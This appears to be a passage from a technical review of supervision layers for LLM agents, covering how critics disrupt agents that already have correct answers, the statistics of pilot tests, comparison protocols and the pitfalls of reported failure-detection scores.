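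A high failure rate doesn't guarantee that supervision will help. Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks and still did slightly worse with the critic. In another test, Qwen wrote each software fix in a single attempt, without tools or a chance to react to results. It failed 90% of the time, but neither intervention improved its success rate, because it had no way to recover.

The disruptions all came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one task, the agent had to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who was in *Scream 2*. It had the answer immediately, but the critic objected, so the agent started a search, which triggered another objection. The agent used all 18 steps without giving an answer. On HotPotQA, supervision raised the share of tasks that MiniMax left unanswered from 3.3% to 46.1%.

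Calibration explains part of the difference between agents. It cut interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax.

### Why a better critic would not have solved the problem

Vasudev and colleagues changed one part of the layer at a time, mostly with Qwen on HotPotQA. They tried six alarm thresholds, and the best gave a success rate of 54%, below the 57% without supervision. The layer scored 51.0% with the critic at its usual threshold and 49.0% when it intervened equally often without the critic's judgement. These small differences could be noise, because the layer scored 54.7% with the critic at the same threshold in the main experiment. Still, they suggest that most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all.

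Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53.0%, almost as good as the critic at its best threshold. On ALFWorld, however, unrestricted interventions produced small gains and late ones produced none. A rule against early interventions may therefore work better for short questions, where the first answer is often right, than for long tasks.

More detailed messages had mixed effects. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

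They also calculated the most that a perfect predictor could achieve by intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. It would cause no disruptions, so the success rate would rise by p × r. On HotPotQA, the gain would be 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. These limits apply only to undoing an action, and a better intervention, such as more useful advice, could have a higher limit.

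Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively, but that requires a perfect judge of finished answers. The critic chose the right run in only 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. For a coding agent with good tests, though, a second attempt may be a better use of money than a supervisor.

### What a 50-task pilot can tell a builder

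Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before a builder turns on a supervisor. Their own pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks and gave p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 0.82, so the pilot favoured supervision. The predicted gain was

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

or about 4.5 points. But 50 tasks at this failure rate contain only about five baseline successes, which is too few to measure how often supervision disrupts one.

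The published rates must come from more than one run per task, because one run on each of the 50 tasks could give a failure rate of 0.88 (44 failures) or 0.90 (45 failures) but nothing in between. The rates are consistent with three seeds per task, the number used in the main experiments. Three seeds would give 150 pairs of runs, with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes.

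With 9 disruptions in 16 successes, the 95% interval for d is about 33% to 77%. This interval is too narrow, because several of the 16 successes probably come from the same task. Three disruptions in five independent successes would give an interval of 23% to 88%.

The uncertainty about d alone wouldn't reverse the decision here, because the agent has so few successes to lose. Even if d were 77%, the predicted gain would be about 2 points. But r is uncertain too. With C recoveries and B disruptions in N pairs, the standard error of the change in success is approximately

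√(C + B − (C − B)² / N) / N

The pilot's standard error is 3.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 11.2, so the pilot does not rule out slight harm from supervision. The method recommended for pilots is undoing actions with the calibrated critic, and in the full test it gained only 1.1 points for Qwen and 0.3 for GLM.

This table shows how many pairs of runs would be enough if the pilot's rates were right and every pair came from a different task. The last two rows assume an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

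| Aim | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Measure d to within 10 points | About 860, to get 95 baseline successes |
| Detect a gain of 4.5 points | About 640 |
| Detect a gain of 2.8 points | About 1,700 |

A small pilot is still worth running, because 50 tasks are enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax's. If no collapse appears, the builder knows only that the layer probably isn't disastrous.

Chance can also inflate both r and d. If an agent has an even chance of solving a task each time it tries, half of its successes would on average become failures on a second run, even if nobody intervened. Much of the pilot's 56% disruption rate may therefore be due to chance. This doesn't bias the overall change in success, because chance creates as many false recoveries as false disruptions on average.

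Builders also shouldn't take r and d from published tables. In Vasudev and colleagues' main results, supervision never raised GLM's success rate on HotPotQA or GAIA. Yet their combined counts for those two benchmarks list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, which would be a clear improvement, so the counts either contain an error or measure something else.

### A test protocol

A builder should compare the full layer with several simpler versions:

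| Version | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | The overall effect of the layer |
| Agent alone, run again | How many outcomes change by chance |
| Agent with a step limit | Whether the layer does more than end long runs |
| Agent with reminders at fixed intervals | Whether the timing of alarms matters |
| Agent alone, with the layer's budget | Whether the gain comes from extra computation |

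The versions should start from the same conditions, including the task, files, tools, model settings and step limit. To test a single intervention, a builder can split a run into two copies at the alarm, as Ji and colleagues did with Sentry. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, where they sometimes replaced an ALFWorld agent's current observation with an outdated one. In one copy, the agent looked at its surroundings again, and in the other it carried on.

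Among 106 tasks, the extra look recovered 17 and disrupted 10 when the observation was outdated, and recovered 2 and disrupted 6 when it was accurate. Reporting only the average gain of 6.6 points with outdated observations would leave out the 10 disrupted tasks.

In a separate group of tasks, Xiao and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent looked again but didn't see the result. Looking again normally recovered ten tasks, and this version recovered eight of the same ten. Most of the recoveries therefore didn't require new information. Simply comparing runs with and without the intervention wouldn't have shown this.

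Copying a run works best when the model always gives the same output for the same input. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee this, so the builder still needs several runs of each version. The builder also needs full runs, because repeated interventions can do harm that no single split reveals.

Five seeds per task is a reasonable start. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), which tests agents on altered inputs, uses that number. But repeated runs on the same questions are not all independent, as *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) notes, so intervals should come from resampling whole tasks with all their runs, as Xiao and colleagues did. If the budget allows either more tasks or more seeds, adding tasks is usually more informative.

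For a single run of each task, McNemar's test compares the number of recoveries with the number of disruptions and ignores tasks whose outcome didn't change. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of medical-imaging knowledge, uses the exact version of the test when fewer than 25 outcomes differ. For the 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions in the first table, the exact p-value is 0.48, so that run alone is weak evidence that supervision did harm.

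Supervised and unsupervised agents should be compared at equal compute, because the compute used for a supervisor's model calls could instead go to more work by the agent. Liu and colleagues report that LivePlan increased DeepSeek-V3's average cost per issue on SWE-bench Pro from $0.05 to $0.15. A fair comparison would let the unsupervised agent spend the same $0.15, perhaps on extra attempts, with a test to choose among the results.

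The fixed reminders should be as frequent as the layer's own interventions. In Liu and colleagues' tests of LivePlan, advice given at fixed intervals accounted for much of the gain. Xiao and colleagues trained a router to predict when another look would help. The router raised success by 3.0 points, and a simpler anomaly detector that intervened about as often raised it by 2.0 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to +2.7 points, so the router may have no advantage over the detector.

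The builder should choose the task types before seeing the results, then calculate p, r and d for each, because an average across types can hide one for which the layer should be off. The router gained 9.3 points when observations were two steps out of date, but only 1.3 when they were one step out of date or missing. It never intervened when observations were accurate.

Supervision needs to be tested again when the agent's model changes, because a stronger agent has fewer failures to recover and more successes to lose. With the r and d from the first table, a fall in the failure rate from 70% to 40% would turn a gain of 6 points into a loss of 5. The monitor may also become less accurate. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models and found that failures were generally harder to predict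 for stronger ones. When a predictor had to distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task, its AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

### Signs of a weak claim

A high detection score is weak evidence that supervision helps unless someone has also measured what happens after the alarms. It may not even show that the monitor can recognise a failing run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within either task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score.

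The same thing happened in a collection of 80,036 runs, where predicting failure only from how often each model failed each task gave an AUROC of 0.945. Monitors that read the beginning of a run had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. In a simulation based on recorded runs, stopping runs early solved more tasks only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the token budget. Other interventions may need less accuracy, but a builder should ask for any monitor's within-task score before relying on it.

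A detector's score should also be reported alongside the score of a simple rule that ignores the content of the agent's run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that counting steps detected failures on customer-service tasks with an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.787 for a detector based on the model's activations. Counting steps worked better for airline tasks (0.769) than for retail tasks (0.585), so this comparison should also be reported separately for each task type. A rule that always named the last step as the cause of a failure was correct 67–96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

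Labels are suspect when the monitor's own model supplied them, as it did for the 35 examples that Khan and Khan used to train their probe. Labels should come from something the monitor doesn't control, such as hidden tests or the final state of a database. Naagarajan and Streif checked a language-model judge against the database and found that the judge labeled 99% of runs as failures. Its AUROC was 0.433, no better than guessing.

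A monitor may also do well only on the data its developer collected. Dubey (2026) reports in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* that a statistical monitor caught 54% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 17%. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran Dubey's released monitor on a different set of programming tasks, its AUROC stayed between 0.44 and 0.55 for the first 30 steps.

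Token savings mean little unless we also know how many successful runs were lost. A supervisor that stopped every run at the first step would save nearly all the tokens but complete almost no tasks. Chen and colleagues report that LeBet saved 34.46% of tokens but lost 3 of 22 successful runs.
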